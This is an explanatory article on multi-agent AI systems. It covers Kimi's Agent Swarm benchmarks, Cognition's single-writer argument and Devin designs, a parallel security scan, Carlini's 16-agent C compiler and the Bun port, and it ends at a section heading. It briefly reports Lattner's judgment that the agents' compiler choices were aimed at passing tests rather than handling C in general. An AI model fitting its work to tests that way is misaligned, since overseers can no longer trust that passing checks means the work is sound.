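Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 8, 10 and 30 steps. The total is 1 + 8 + 10 + 30 = 49 steps, but only 1 + 30 = 31 of them are critical steps. The table shows what happens if the orchestrator divides the work differently.

| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
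|---|---|---|
| Jobs of 8, 10 and 30 steps | 49 | 31 |
| The 8-step job split into two of 4 | 49 | 31 |
| The 30-step job split into three of 10, all run at once | 49 | 11 |
| The 30-step job split into three of 10, each needing the one before | 51 | 33 |

Splitting the shortest job adds a subagent and saves no time, while splitting the longest into three parts cuts the critical steps by almost two thirds, but only if the parts are independent. If each part needs the one before it, the orchestrator has to run three stages and take a step to start each, which makes the run slightly longer.

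Critical steps resemble serial depth, but they measure how a particular orchestrator ran a task rather than a property of the task itself. A run can't have fewer critical steps than the task's serial depth, and it often has more because each stage lasts until its slowest subagent finishes, as in Anthropic's batches.

The measure does not reflect how many subagents run in parallel. A hundred subagents that take ten steps each add no more critical steps than one that takes ten, but they cost a hundred times as much. Reading their reports counts as one orchestrator step, whether there are two reports or a hundred. Training on this measure therefore teaches the orchestrator to save running time, but gives it little incentive to save money and perhaps too little to limit the number of handoffs.

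### What the orchestrator practised on

The training tasks favoured delegation as well. The Kimi Team wrote artificial requests that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step and tool limits. Some required a wide search through many independent sources. Others, which the team calls "deep search", required several lines of reasoning that the orchestrator combined at the end. The requests also included analysing long documents and downloading many files. None of them told the orchestrator to work in parallel.

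The orchestrator's accuracy and the number of subagents it ran at once both rose during training. Moonshot says the orchestrator learned whether to split a task, as well as how. It probably learned a good deal about how, but the tasks were chosen to reward splitting, so parallelism would probably have risen even if it never learned when to leave a task whole. A better test would include tasks that can't be divided, such as the question about the forum user's comments, and check whether the orchestrator does them without subagents.

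### Gains in accuracy

The Kimi Team compared Agent Swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three benchmarks: BrowseComp, which Anthropic also used; WideSearch; and one of Moonshot's own. WideSearch tasks require an agent to collect many pieces of information from different sources. The item F1 score for WideSearch combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of wanted items that the agent found, so an agent that returns half the wanted items and makes no mistakes gets 67%.

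| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, with a single agent that clears its context | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| WideSearch, item F1 | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

The two BrowseComp rows use different single-agent baselines. In the first, an agent that filled its context window of 256,000 tokens failed the question. In the second, the system deleted the agent's history whenever it grew too long and let the agent continue. Deleting the history raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, about 80% of the swarm's gain over the first baseline. Most of that gain may therefore come from not running out of context, which a single agent can manage without helpers.

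The remaining 3.5 points are only modest evidence for dividing the work, because the Kimi Team ran BrowseComp only once. A graph in *Kimi K2.5* also shows the swarm reaching higher accuracy than the history-deleting agent with far fewer critical steps. But the count of critical steps leaves out most of the swarm's work. Each subagent could take up to 100 steps in this test, and the team did not publish how many tokens either side used. As with Anthropic's 90.2% figure, the multi-agent system may have scored higher partly because it did more work.

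On WideSearch, the single agent also failed any question that overflowed its context window. The Kimi Team reports no second baseline for this benchmark, and some of the 6.3-point gain might disappear against one. The gain is larger on the in-house benchmark, as expected of a test Moonshot designed to reward parallel work.

These comparisons all test a swarm with a trained orchestrator against a single agent. None also tests the same swarm with an orchestrator that had only written instructions, so the results can't show whether training the orchestrator gained Moonshot anything over Anthropic's method of writing rules.

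### Gains in speed

The evidence on speed comes mainly from WideSearch. The Kimi Team set several target scores and measured how long the single agent and the swarm took to reach each one. The swarm was 3 times as fast at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%.

The times behind these ratios are multiples of a common unit. The single agent's time rose from about 1.8 units at the lowest target to more than 7 at the highest, while the swarm's rose from about 0.6 to 1.6. The swarm's time grew more slowly than the single agent's, but it still increased by a factor of more than two and a half, so Moonshot's description of it as nearly constant is generous.

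This pattern makes sense for a wide search. A higher target means finding more items, and a single agent has to run each extra search after the others, while the swarm can give it to another subagent. The swarm's time still rose, presumably because some of the extra work went to the slowest subagents or to the orchestrator. The last items may also be harder to find.

It is less clear whether the team measured time or counted steps. The technical report calls the quantity "execution time", while the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, says that the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps and translates this into a time saving of "up to" 4.5 times. The two figures need not match, because opening a slow website takes longer than running a short calculation, and an orchestrator takes longer to read a hundred reports than to read two. The post also mentions an 80% cut in running time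 in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speedup, but doesn't describe the tasks.

The qualification has since disappeared from at least one of the company's pages. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* states that the system is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, presenting the best result on one benchmark as the system's general speedup.

Even the full 4.5-fold speedup is modest for a system that can run 100 subagents, since five could achieve it with independent work and no overhead. It still saves WideSearch users substantial time, and the answers are better. The comparison stops at a target score of 70%, just below the single agent's average of 72.7%. For targets above that average, the gain is mainly in accuracy, because the single agent usually doesn't reach them at all.

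### Tasks without a swarm result

Moonshot's tests cover search, bulk downloading, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words. The writing task is perhaps the most interesting, because chapters that different agents write at the same time can easily contradict each other. But Moonshot published only a combined score for its in-house benchmark, so we can't tell how well the system did on writing.

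There is no swarm result for coding. Kimi K2.5 solved 76.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real programs, but the agent in that test had tools only for tasks such as running commands and editing files, not for creating subagents. The technical report also gives no swarm scores for mathematics or for operating a computer through its screen. In these tasks, each action often depends on the result of the last, so the WideSearch results don't show how the trained orchestrator would handle them.

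A demonstration in the technical report gives a small hint about which tasks split well. A user supplied 32 videos, totaling 24 hours, of a complete playthrough of the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one for each video, and each saved its analysis to a file. The orchestrator then read all 32 files to choose the best scenes, started nine more subagents to cut the clips, and wrote the web page itself. The subagents worked in parallel on separate videos and clips, while the orchestrator chose the scenes and wrote the code because both tasks required an overview of all the material.

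The demonstration provides less evidence about what training achieved. According to the orchestrator's own notes, it had a file of written instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos, so in this case it was following a rule, much like Anthropic's orchestrator.

### More subagents and newer models

An outside test suggests that Kimi K2.5 is better at starting subagents than at saving time with them. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as orchestrators by the average number of subagents running at once and by speedup, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with only a moderate number of subagents. In the worked example, the useful split needed only two extra subagents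 because it divided the longest job. Adding subagents to the shorter jobs would have saved no time.

Moonshot nevertheless raised the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps per task in Kimi K2.5 to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026. A run that used both limits in full would average 15 steps per subagent under the old limits and about 13 under the new ones, so the upgrade allows wider searches without giving each subagent more steps. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes K2.6 creating 300 subagents for the request about 100 YouTube niches, but doesn't compare their answers with those of the earlier 100 subagents. The survey from May treats the higher numbers as limits on what users can run, not as new evidence that training an orchestrator works.

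Agent Swarm later moved to Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July 2026, and the company still lists a maximum of 300 subagents. K3 has a context window of a million tokens, about four times K2.5's, so a single agent can search for much longer before it has to delete anything. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a description published with the model, K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp. If K3 worked as a single agent in that test, changing the model added 16.3 points to the score of the history-deleting K2.5 agent, while giving K2.5 a swarm added 3.5.

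The newest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 23, 2026, and is a version of K3 with further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* emphasises coding, 3D modelling and financial research, and reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical tasks at a computer's command line. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) says the biggest improvements were on tests in which an agent must carry out a sequence of actions. Independent testers measured 13% for K3 and 67% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench. Agents at a command line typically run a program, see how it fails and then decide what to change, so they need to be good at long chains of steps, which extra subagents can't shorten.

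## Devin and the case for a single writer

Programming consists largely of such chains of steps, and Cognition's advice in June 2025 against building multi-agent systems came from its experience selling Devin, a programming agent. Devin takes a job from a person, works on it on a remote computer and returns a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that somebody can check and merge into the codebase. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, explained the advice in an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Ten months later he revised it in a second essay, which accepts extra agents as long as only one of them writes. By then Cognition was offering customers a version of Devin in which many agents write code at once, so it isn't obvious that the company follows its own rule.

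### Decisions that nobody writes down

After working on a codebase for an hour, an orchestrator has read files, asked the user questions and dropped ideas that failed. Little of this fits into a subagent's written assignment. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a guide to the essay, Yan therefore wants agents to share full traces (the complete record of what an agent has read and done), not just single messages.

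Sharing traces isn't enough, because every action involves unstated decisions. A programmer who writes one function chooses names, a library, a date format and a way of reporting errors, and the rest of the program has to be consistent with those choices.

Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* follows it through two rounds. In the first, one subagent builds the moving background, with the pipes and their hit boxes (the invisible outlines that determine whether the bird has crashed), and another builds the bird. Both misunderstand the task. The background looks like Super Mario Bros., and the bird neither looks nor moves like the one in the game. A third agent then has to combine the two.

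In the second round, both subagents get the whole request, so they know they are making Flappy Bird. Both parts are recognisable, but their visual styles differ. The request never said whether to draw in chunky pixels or smooth cartoon shapes, and either would work if both subagents chose the same one. Sharing the orchestrator's full trace wouldn't help here, because nobody had chosen a style when the subagents started. Each subagent chose one later, without seeing the other's choice.

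As a rough calculation, suppose the two parts have to agree on *k* open decisions, and the subagents agree on each with probability *p*. If the decisions are independent, the parts fit together with probability *p*ᵏ, which is about 35% for ten decisions at *p* = 90%. Two copies of the same model probably make similar choices, so *p* may well be higher, but even at 99%, fifty decisions leave about a 40% chance of at least one clash. If the second subagent waits for the first to finish and reads its code, they should agree nearly every time, but then they no longer run in parallel.

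Cosine, which sells a rival coding agent, calls the example a straw man. Its *You Should Build Multi-Agents* argues that in real systems an orchestrator keeps the global context and holds the subagents to a shared vision. This is a fair answer to the Flappy Bird example. An orchestrator could settle the drawing style, the size of the bird and the speed of the pipes in advance, so that both subagents could work in parallel. But it can only settle the decisions it foresees, and in a large codebase many decisions arise partway through the work.

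The subagents could also ask each other questions. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, he says this takes more intelligence than it seems to. Good colleagues keep track of what the other person knows and still needs to be told, and models were not yet capable of this. He limited his verdict to the time, saying that collaborating agents made for fragile systems "in 2025".

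### One agent, with or without a shortened history

Yan's main alternative is a single agent that does the subtasks one after another in the same context, so each step can take account of every earlier one. This is slower than working in parallel, and a long job overflows the agent's context window.

For those jobs, Yan proposed a second model that compresses the history into the details and decisions that later steps will need. Cognition trained a smaller model to do this. Yan warned that the approach takes a lot of work to get right, and he recommended it only for tasks hard enough to justify the effort.

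Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, objected that a system with a compression model is itself a multi-agent system. If an agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, a model that only shortens text isn't one. But the objection has some merit, because the next step loses whatever the compressor drops, just as it loses whatever a subagent leaves out of its handoff. The main difference is that, with a compressor, no other agent is making conflicting decisions at the same time, though the agent may later contradict a decision the compressor dropped.

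Running two models in sequence prevents them from making conflicting decisions at the same time, but the handoff between them can still fail. Some code editors had a large model describe a change in words and a small, cheap model rewrite the file to match. According to *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a discussion that quotes the essay, Yan considered these systems "very faulty". The large model had often left out a detail that the small one needed.

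### When reading contains decisions too

The day after Yan's essay appeared, Anthropic published its report on the Research feature, which described the large gain from using a team of agents. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) argued that the two posts disagreed less than their titles suggested. Cognition's agents mostly write, while Anthropic's mostly read, which is much easier to do in parallel. LangChain pointed out that Anthropic's system also has a single agent write the final report.

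Yan had noticed the same division in Claude Code and another coding agent, OpenCode, which both restricted their subagents to reading tasks.

Agents that only read can still make decisions that have to agree. This is most obvious when the assignment is vague, as it was when Anthropic's subagents researched different semiconductor shortages. Agents also have to use the same definitions. If ten subagents each count the AI companies in a different country, and one includes chip makers while another leaves them out, each count may be correct by its own definition, but the total is useless.

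AI Engineer's *Multi-agent systems* gives a software example, in which one agent inspects the code that produces some data while another inspects the code that uses it. The two inspections can run at the same time, but somebody still has to check both reports against the same interface. If one agent assumes that a price is in dollars and the other assumes it is in cents, each may report that its part works. When reports contradict each other outright, as Yan observed, the main agent has to resolve the conflict without having seen what the subagents saw.

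Some writing also needs almost no coordination, such as translating ten unrelated letters. Floyd's criterion is whether an agent can finish its piece without knowing what the other agents decided. This is a better test than the split between reading and writing, though that split is a quick way to guess the answer.

It is a good guess partly because conflicts between readers are easier to repair than conflicts between writers. The orchestrator in the counting example can ask one subagent to count again. If two agents have written conflicting code, other code may already depend on both versions.

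### Extra agents that give advice

Yan's second essay, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working* (April 22, 2026), describes the designs Cognition endorses as a narrower class, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents may find problems, give advice or plan, but the changes come from one continuous line of work.

The best-documented of these designs is a review loop. Devin writes a pull request, and a separate agent, Devin Review, checks it for bugs. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed account of the essay, reports that the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request. About 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes, which works out to slightly more than one severe bug per pull request. Devin fixes the bugs it accepts, and the reviewer checks again. This often goes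 on for several rounds, and the reviewer finds new bugs each time.

The reviewer starts without any of the writer's history, even though Yan had told developers to share full traces. He gives two main reasons. First, models reason less well over long contexts, and the writer's context is long after hours of reading files and running commands. The reviewer starts with only the changes and reads whatever else it needs. Second, the reviewer has to work backwards from the code to its purpose, so it may question something the writer took for granted, such as an insecure design that the user had asked for.

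This avoids the Flappy Bird problem because Devin filters the reviewer's opinions before they affect the code. It compares them with what it knows of the user's wishes and discards those that are out of scope or contradict an instruction. Its disagreements with the reviewer therefore provide useful information, rather than causing defects in the program as disagreements between two writers would.

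The two review figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed or how many of its warnings were false. They also don't show how much the clean context matters. To test that, Cognition would have to give a second reviewer the writer's full history and compare what the two reviewers find.

Another design, which Yan calls the "smart friend", pairs a fast, cheap model that does the work with a stronger one it can consult. Cognition tried this in October 2025 with its own SWE-1.5 as the worker and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser. The design is difficult because the weaker model has to recognize when it needs help. Cognition's remedies include making it consult the adviser at least once per task, or whenever it meets a merge conflict. Cognition also found that the worker should pass on its whole context and ask a broad question, such as what to do next, since a narrow question may already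 rest on a mistake. If the worker has never opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and then ask again.

The combination was fast and cheap, but SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at identifying when to call the stronger model. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. The design worked well with two strong models, such as Claude and GPT, where the worker calls whichever model is better at a task such as debugging or writing tests. But using two strong models weakens the original case for the design, which was to avoid paying for a strong model most of the time.

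Neither design saves time through parallel work. A reviewer can't start until there is code to review, and a worker that has asked for advice waits for the answer. Both designs lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps, and the added steps are meant to improve the code.

### Many Devins and one codebase

The remaining design in the essay does run agents in parallel. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced it on March 19, a month before the essay. An orchestrator Devin divides a large job and starts other Devins, each in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files, browser and command line). The orchestrator can message them while they work, put them to sleep or stop them, and read their full traces to improve how it divides the next job. Yan's essay describes using this design for jobs such as a feature that needs ten pull requests, or a week of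 work.

Some of Cognition's suggested uses are reading tasks. One assigns a Devin to each page of an application to test that page in a new colour scheme and report back with screenshots. Another runs a security audit with one Devin per package, ten at a time. Others involve a good deal of writing, such as replacing one icon library with another throughout a codebase, or converting all of an application's components to a newer code style, with a separate Devin for each batch.

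Floyd reconciles the managed Devins with the single-writer rule by saying that the manager "keeps the one write to itself". That describes the audit well enough, but in the icon migration several Devins change code at the same time, each on its own machine.

Separate machines stop one Devin from overwriting a file while another is using it, and they let each run its own tests. But the changes still have to end up in the same codebase, and if two Devins made different choices, the conflict will show up late. UT Austin's slides list the belief that separate working copies eliminate coordination conflicts as a common misunderstanding of parallel subagents. Cognition seems to agree, since its manager "resolves any conflicts".

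The icon example suggests a better explanation of why this can work. Cognition's prompt tells the manager to write a reusable instruction before it starts the other Devins. If that instruction lists which new icon replaces each old one, the shared decisions are already made, and ten Devins can carry them out without consulting one another. If an old icon has no counterpart and the instruction doesn't mention it, the Devins may choose different replacements, which is the same problem as drawing birds in different styles.

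Managed Devins therefore break the literal single-writer rule when they write, but they follow a weaker version in which each piece has one writer and one agent makes the decisions that the pieces share. The weaker version is probably more useful, but it depends on the manager foreseeing those decisions. If a Devin discovers something midway that should change other Devins' work, it needs a way to tell them, which Cognition still lists as an open problem.

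The company also tried letting Devins contact one another freely. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 podcast with Yan, Cognition describes the result as "really chaotic". From day to day, people used one Devin to divide the work into isolated pieces. The essay likewise dismisses swarms of agents negotiating with one another as mostly a distraction.

In the same podcast, Yan describes an experiment in which Cognition had agents build entire products and merged every change automatically without review, so nobody looked after the shared decisions. As of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. By then, changing the colour of a button meant finding ten versions of it, one in a slightly different shade. Sequential writers also need to know the earlier decisions, because an agent that starts work without reading what another wrote the day before can easily create another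 version of the button.

Cognition's March announcement gives no figures for how fast managed Devins work or how often their work conflicts. Floyd cites an eightfold rise in Devin's use over six months among the company's most cautious business customers as evidence that the new designs aren't just theory. But that figure covers all use of Devin, so the rise may have come from greater use of the single agent.

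### A security scan divided among readers

Cognition has published far more about a system in which the parallel agents only investigate. Its *Agentic MapReduce* (July 1, 2026) describes a security scan that divides a codebase among many Devins. The name comes from MapReduce, a method from the 2000s for processing large amounts of data on many computers. Each computer processes one part of the data, and a later step combines the results.

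A single agent is badly suited to this job. It spends much of its time deciding where to look, carries notes on one part of the program into its work on the next, and stops when it judges that it has seen enough. Cognition cites *FastContext*, a study by Zhang and colleagues of 300 coding-agent runs, which found that reading and searching took up 56% of the turns that used a tool.

The scan goes through five stages, in this order:

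1. A Devin studies the codebase and writes selectors, search patterns for code that might matter to an attacker, such as login checks or places where the program accepts data from outside.
2. Ordinary software runs the selectors over every file and sorts the matching files into batches.
3. One Devin per batch investigates the matches, all at the same time, and reports any vulnerabilities.
4. A single Devin removes duplicates, ranks the findings and looks for connections between them.
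5. For each serious finding, a separate Devin tries to carry out the attack on a running copy of the program.

The fourth stage deals with dependencies between parts of the task that went to different workers. In Cognition's example, one worker finds a page that reveals an identification number to anyone who asks. Another finds a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server, but only with such a number. Together, the two flaws let anyone take over the server, and no single worker could have seen this.

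The combining agent, though, works from the workers' findings without rereading the code, and it ignores workers that reported none. If the worker assigned to the leaky page considers a visible number harmless and doesn't report it, the combining agent can't connect that number to other findings.

Cognition says that its method guarantees coverage by construction, but the guarantee applies only to files that match a selector. Some worker has to account for each of those files, and no worker receives the others. Users can at least read and correct the selectors, which they can't do with an agent's judgment that it has looked everywhere. Cognition's own documentation, *Security Swarm*, says that no scanner can guarantee complete coverage. It now describes this version as a legacy product, replaced by Devin Security 2.0.

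Cognition's *Evaluating Security Swarm* reports a test on 50 real vulnerabilities in 14 programming languages. Each vulnerability became known after the models' training cutoff, and each scanner received the code from just before the fix. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Scanner | Known vulnerabilities found (of 50) | Average cost per scan | Cost per vulnerability found |
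|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Security Swarm | 36 | $90.23 | $125 |
| Claude Security | 34 | $131.87 | $194 |
| Codex Security | 24 | not given | not given |
| Cursor Security | 13 | $4.60 | $18 |

Devin found the most vulnerabilities, but only two more than Claude Security, too few to rank them with much confidence. Cognition also says that Devin leads on economics, but this is true only against Claude Security. Cursor Security cost about a seventh as much as Devin per vulnerability found, though it missed most of them. The test doesn't count false alarms, because nobody knows how many other real flaws these programs contain, but it also gives no credit for finding one of those flaws.

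None of this isolates the effect of dividing the work. The rival scanners differ from Devin in many other ways, and the test didn't include a single Devin with the same budget. Cognition also favoured small and medium-sized projects, where dividing the scan should help least. The smallest has ten files, which make at most two batches at the default size of five files each.

In *Rebuilding Cognition's Agentic MapReduce*, Rickard describes an independent rebuild of the system. He split each codebase by folder among three workers, had another agent combine their findings, and repeated this three times, using each round's findings to assign the next round's work. He tested 13 projects, at an average of $26.70 each, before reaching his usage limit. The system found the target vulnerability in 6 of them and other confirmed vulnerabilities in 2 more. The success rate isn't comparable with Cognition's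 because Rickard tested fewer projects and gave the agents only a one-line instruction.

In one project, the combining agent found the target by putting together the work of all three workers. In another, the first round found only neighbouring flaws and the second found the target, so the later search may have depended on the earlier one. In two projects, including the one with ten files, every worker found the target on the first pass, so two of the three workers were unnecessary.

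A worker assigned a fixed batch of files can't investigate something promising it notices in another worker's files. In August 2026, Anthropic tested a looser arrangement in which 45 agents, with separate machines and a shared forum, looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. According to PentesterLab (2026), the agents decided where to look, shared tools and checked one another's findings. They found many flaws that agents with fixed assignments had missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little. Cognition had found free discussion among Devins chaotic, but agents looking for flaws don't have to fit their work into one program, and two that disagree about where to look next may just cover more of the code between them.

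## A C compiler and the Bun port as parallel coding projects

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes Nicholas Carlini's experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler for the C language, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Like the 45 agents that looked for security flaws, these agents chose their own work, but they were all writing the same program. Carlini wanted the compiler to handle the Linux kernel, a notoriously demanding piece of C. Three months later, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 agents to translate Bun, a large existing program, from one programming language into another. Both projects broke the single-writer rule and produced working software.

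### Sixteen agents and a folder of locks

Carlini used no orchestrator. Each agent was an instance of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own copy of the codebase, and a short script restarted it with the same instructions whenever it finished. The instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next. The official version of the code was kept in a shared repository managed by Git, which records changes to a codebase and combines changes from different people.

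To claim a job, an agent wrote a small text file with a name like `parse_if_statement.txt` into a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same job, Git forced the second to pick another. An agent that finished merged the others' latest changes into its own copy, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its lock. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Claude could usually sort them out. (Larger groups of agents at Cursor had more trouble with locks.)

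A lock stops two agents from doing the same job, but it doesn't make them agree on decisions that affect both their jobs. The two Flappy Bird agents could each have held a lock and still drawn in different styles. This problem probably stayed small in the compiler project for two reasons. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) found from the project's history that the first major commit (a recorded set of changes) laid out the basic architecture in one go, so the main decisions were already made when later agents started. Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, also recognised the design as the one that university courses teach and existing compilers use. Such a familiar design makes it even more likely that copies of one model will make the same choices.

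The agents still repeated a good deal of work. Every session began with an empty context window, and on a large codebase an agent spent significant time finding its way around, even though Carlini had the agents keep notes on the project's status. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at about $10 each. Agents also kept writing functions that already existed, like Cognition's ten versions of a button, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. He assigned others to work on the compiler's speed, documentation and overall design.

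### From hundreds of failing tests to one failing kernel

The first phase of the project was easy to divide among agents. Compiler test suites contain many small C programs with known correct results, and while hundreds of them were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Carlini also divided the test runs, because Claude would spend hours on the full suite. A fast option ran a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could detect whether its latest change had broken something, and different agents got different samples.

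Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite or the language Lua. These jobs were far fewer and much bigger, but they were still independent, since Lua can compile whether or not SQLite does.

The agents then got stuck on the Linux kernel. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. The locks presumably didn't help because there was only one visible job to claim. Unlike a test suite, which gives hundreds of results, a kernel either works or doesn't, and the first fault that breaks it hides the others.

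Suppose the compiler has 48 faults that break the kernel, each taking an hour to find and fix. If each fault becomes visible only after the previous one is fixed, the serial depth is 48 hours, however many agents there are. But only the discovery is serial. The repairs don't depend on each other, so an agent can correct the handling of one kind of division without waiting for a correction to an unrelated loop. If all 48 faults had been visible at the start, 16 agents could have fixed them in three hours.

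### Using GCC to separate the faults

Carlini's remedy relied on GCC, a long-established C compiler that builds the kernel correctly. A compiler translates the kernel's source files one at a time, and another program joins the results, so a working kernel can contain files from two compilers. The new test went roughly like this:

1. The test program picks some kernel files at random for Claude's compiler and has GCC compile the rest, which is most of the kernel.
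2. It checks whether the mixed kernel works. If it does, the problem isn't in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If the kernel fails, the test program hands some of those files back to GCC and tries again. A kernel that now works points to the files it handed back, while one that still fails points to those it kept.
4. Repeating this narrows the search to a file that Claude's compiler gets wrong, and an agent repairs the compiler.

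If the test program hands back half the suspects each time, it can narrow 64 files to one in six further tests. Because different agents start from different random files, they tend to end up at different faults. Suppose *b* faults remain, each in a file of its own, and each of the 16 agents arrives at one of them at random. The expected number of different faults they find is then

*b* × [1 − (1 − 1/*b*)¹⁶]

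| Faults remaining | Different faults that 16 agents find, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1 |

When a hundred faults remain, nearly every agent has a different one to work on. Towards the end, agents again start to work on the same ones, though locks can help once each fault has its own name.

This procedure misses faults that appear only when Claude's compiler compiles both files in a particular pair. In a hypothetical example, a function in file A calls one in file B and relies on a certain register, a small store inside the processor, to keep its value during the call. Claude's compiler makes B overwrite that register. If GCC compiles A, the overwrite does no harm because GCC's version of A doesn't use the register. If GCC compiles B, the register keeps its value and Claude's version of A works. The kernel fails only when Claude's compiler compiles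 both files.

Random selection rarely finds such a pair. If Claude's compiler gets a random tenth of the files, a given file is in one test out of ten, but a given pair is in only one out of a hundred. Even when a test includes the pair, splitting the suspects in half separates the two files about half the time. Each half then works by itself, so testing the halves can't narrow the search any further.

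Carlini therefore needed delta debugging, which starts with a set of files that fails and keeps removing small groups as long as the failure persists. Suppose there are eight files, A to H, and the kernel fails only when the new compiler compiles both B and G. Using the new compiler on just A to D, or just E to H, causes no failure. But the kernel still fails when GCC compiles C and D, so the search can drop them, then E and F, then A, then H. The kernel works if GCC compiles either B or G, so those two are the pair.

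The new test added to the total work, since every search takes many builds of the kernel, but it reduced the serial depth much more by turning one serial task into many parallel ones. It required no change to the kernel or to how the agents communicated. The method needs a trusted program that already does the whole job, which people building something new usually don't have.

### How good the compiler was

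The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust. The finished compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families, passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and compiles Doom. It cost just under $20,000 at Anthropic's API prices, for 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. Opus 4.5 had already produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Part of the improvement certainly came from the newer model, but Carlini gives no result for a single Opus 4.6 agent, so nobody can tell how much came from using a team.

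Carlini reports several limitations. The programs Claude's compiler produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. The compiler's assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this has to fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but mostly failed, because new features and fixes frequently broke something that had worked.

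John Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers with randomly generated code, tested Claude's compiler more rigorously. An earlier trial with two of these tools had found that it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr had OpenAI's Codex fix each fault he found with the second tool. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no more faults. He was impressed that the compiler had been so close to correct on the part of C that the tools cover. But he wrote that it "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers, and he called the faults basic, the kind people make when they haven't read the language standard carefully.

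His test also bears on how to divide such work, because a few faults can cause many failures. At a rate of 5 in 101, a run of 200,000 programs would have produced about 10,000 failures, and 11 repairs were enough to eliminate them. If 16 agents had each taken one of those failures, many would have been repairing the same fault.

Lattner judged the compiler a competent textbook implementation, about what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He thought several of its design choices were aimed at passing tests rather than handling C in general, and he doubted that it would work well far beyond its test suite. This weakness is predictable when agents choose their tasks from failing tests, because they won't work on code that the tests don't exercise.

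### What Sumner settled before the port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port it from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic, which makes that model, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using his employer's model. He wanted to move to Rust because many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in releasing memory, and Rust's compiler prevents or reports a large share of these.

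Carlini's agents had to work out what to build from the tests, while Sumner's agents could translate an existing program of 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the architecture and left improvements in style for later, so each Zig file served as the specification for one Rust file.

Even in a close translation, some choices have to be consistent across files. Sumner spent about three hours talking to Claude about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of the guide's 600 lines. One rule forbids Rust's built-in notation for operations that wait, such as reading from a network, and requires agents to keep the Zig version's callbacks (functions that run when the wait is over). If one agent had used the new notation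 and another had kept callbacks, each file might have been fine by itself but unable to work with the other.

A second document dealt with memory. Rust requires programmers to make clear which part of a program owns a piece of data and how long other parts may use it, while Zig leaves programmers to keep track of this themselves. The answer for one file often depends on code in several others, so an agent translating a single file could easily get it wrong. Sumner had agents trace how the program used every field of every data structure and propose a lifetime for the difficult ones. Two reviewing agents checked each proposal, and the results went into a table for the translators. Another round of review removed contradictions between the table and the guide, and Sumner read both documents himself. He then tried the whole procedure on three files.

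### Sixty-four agents on one machine

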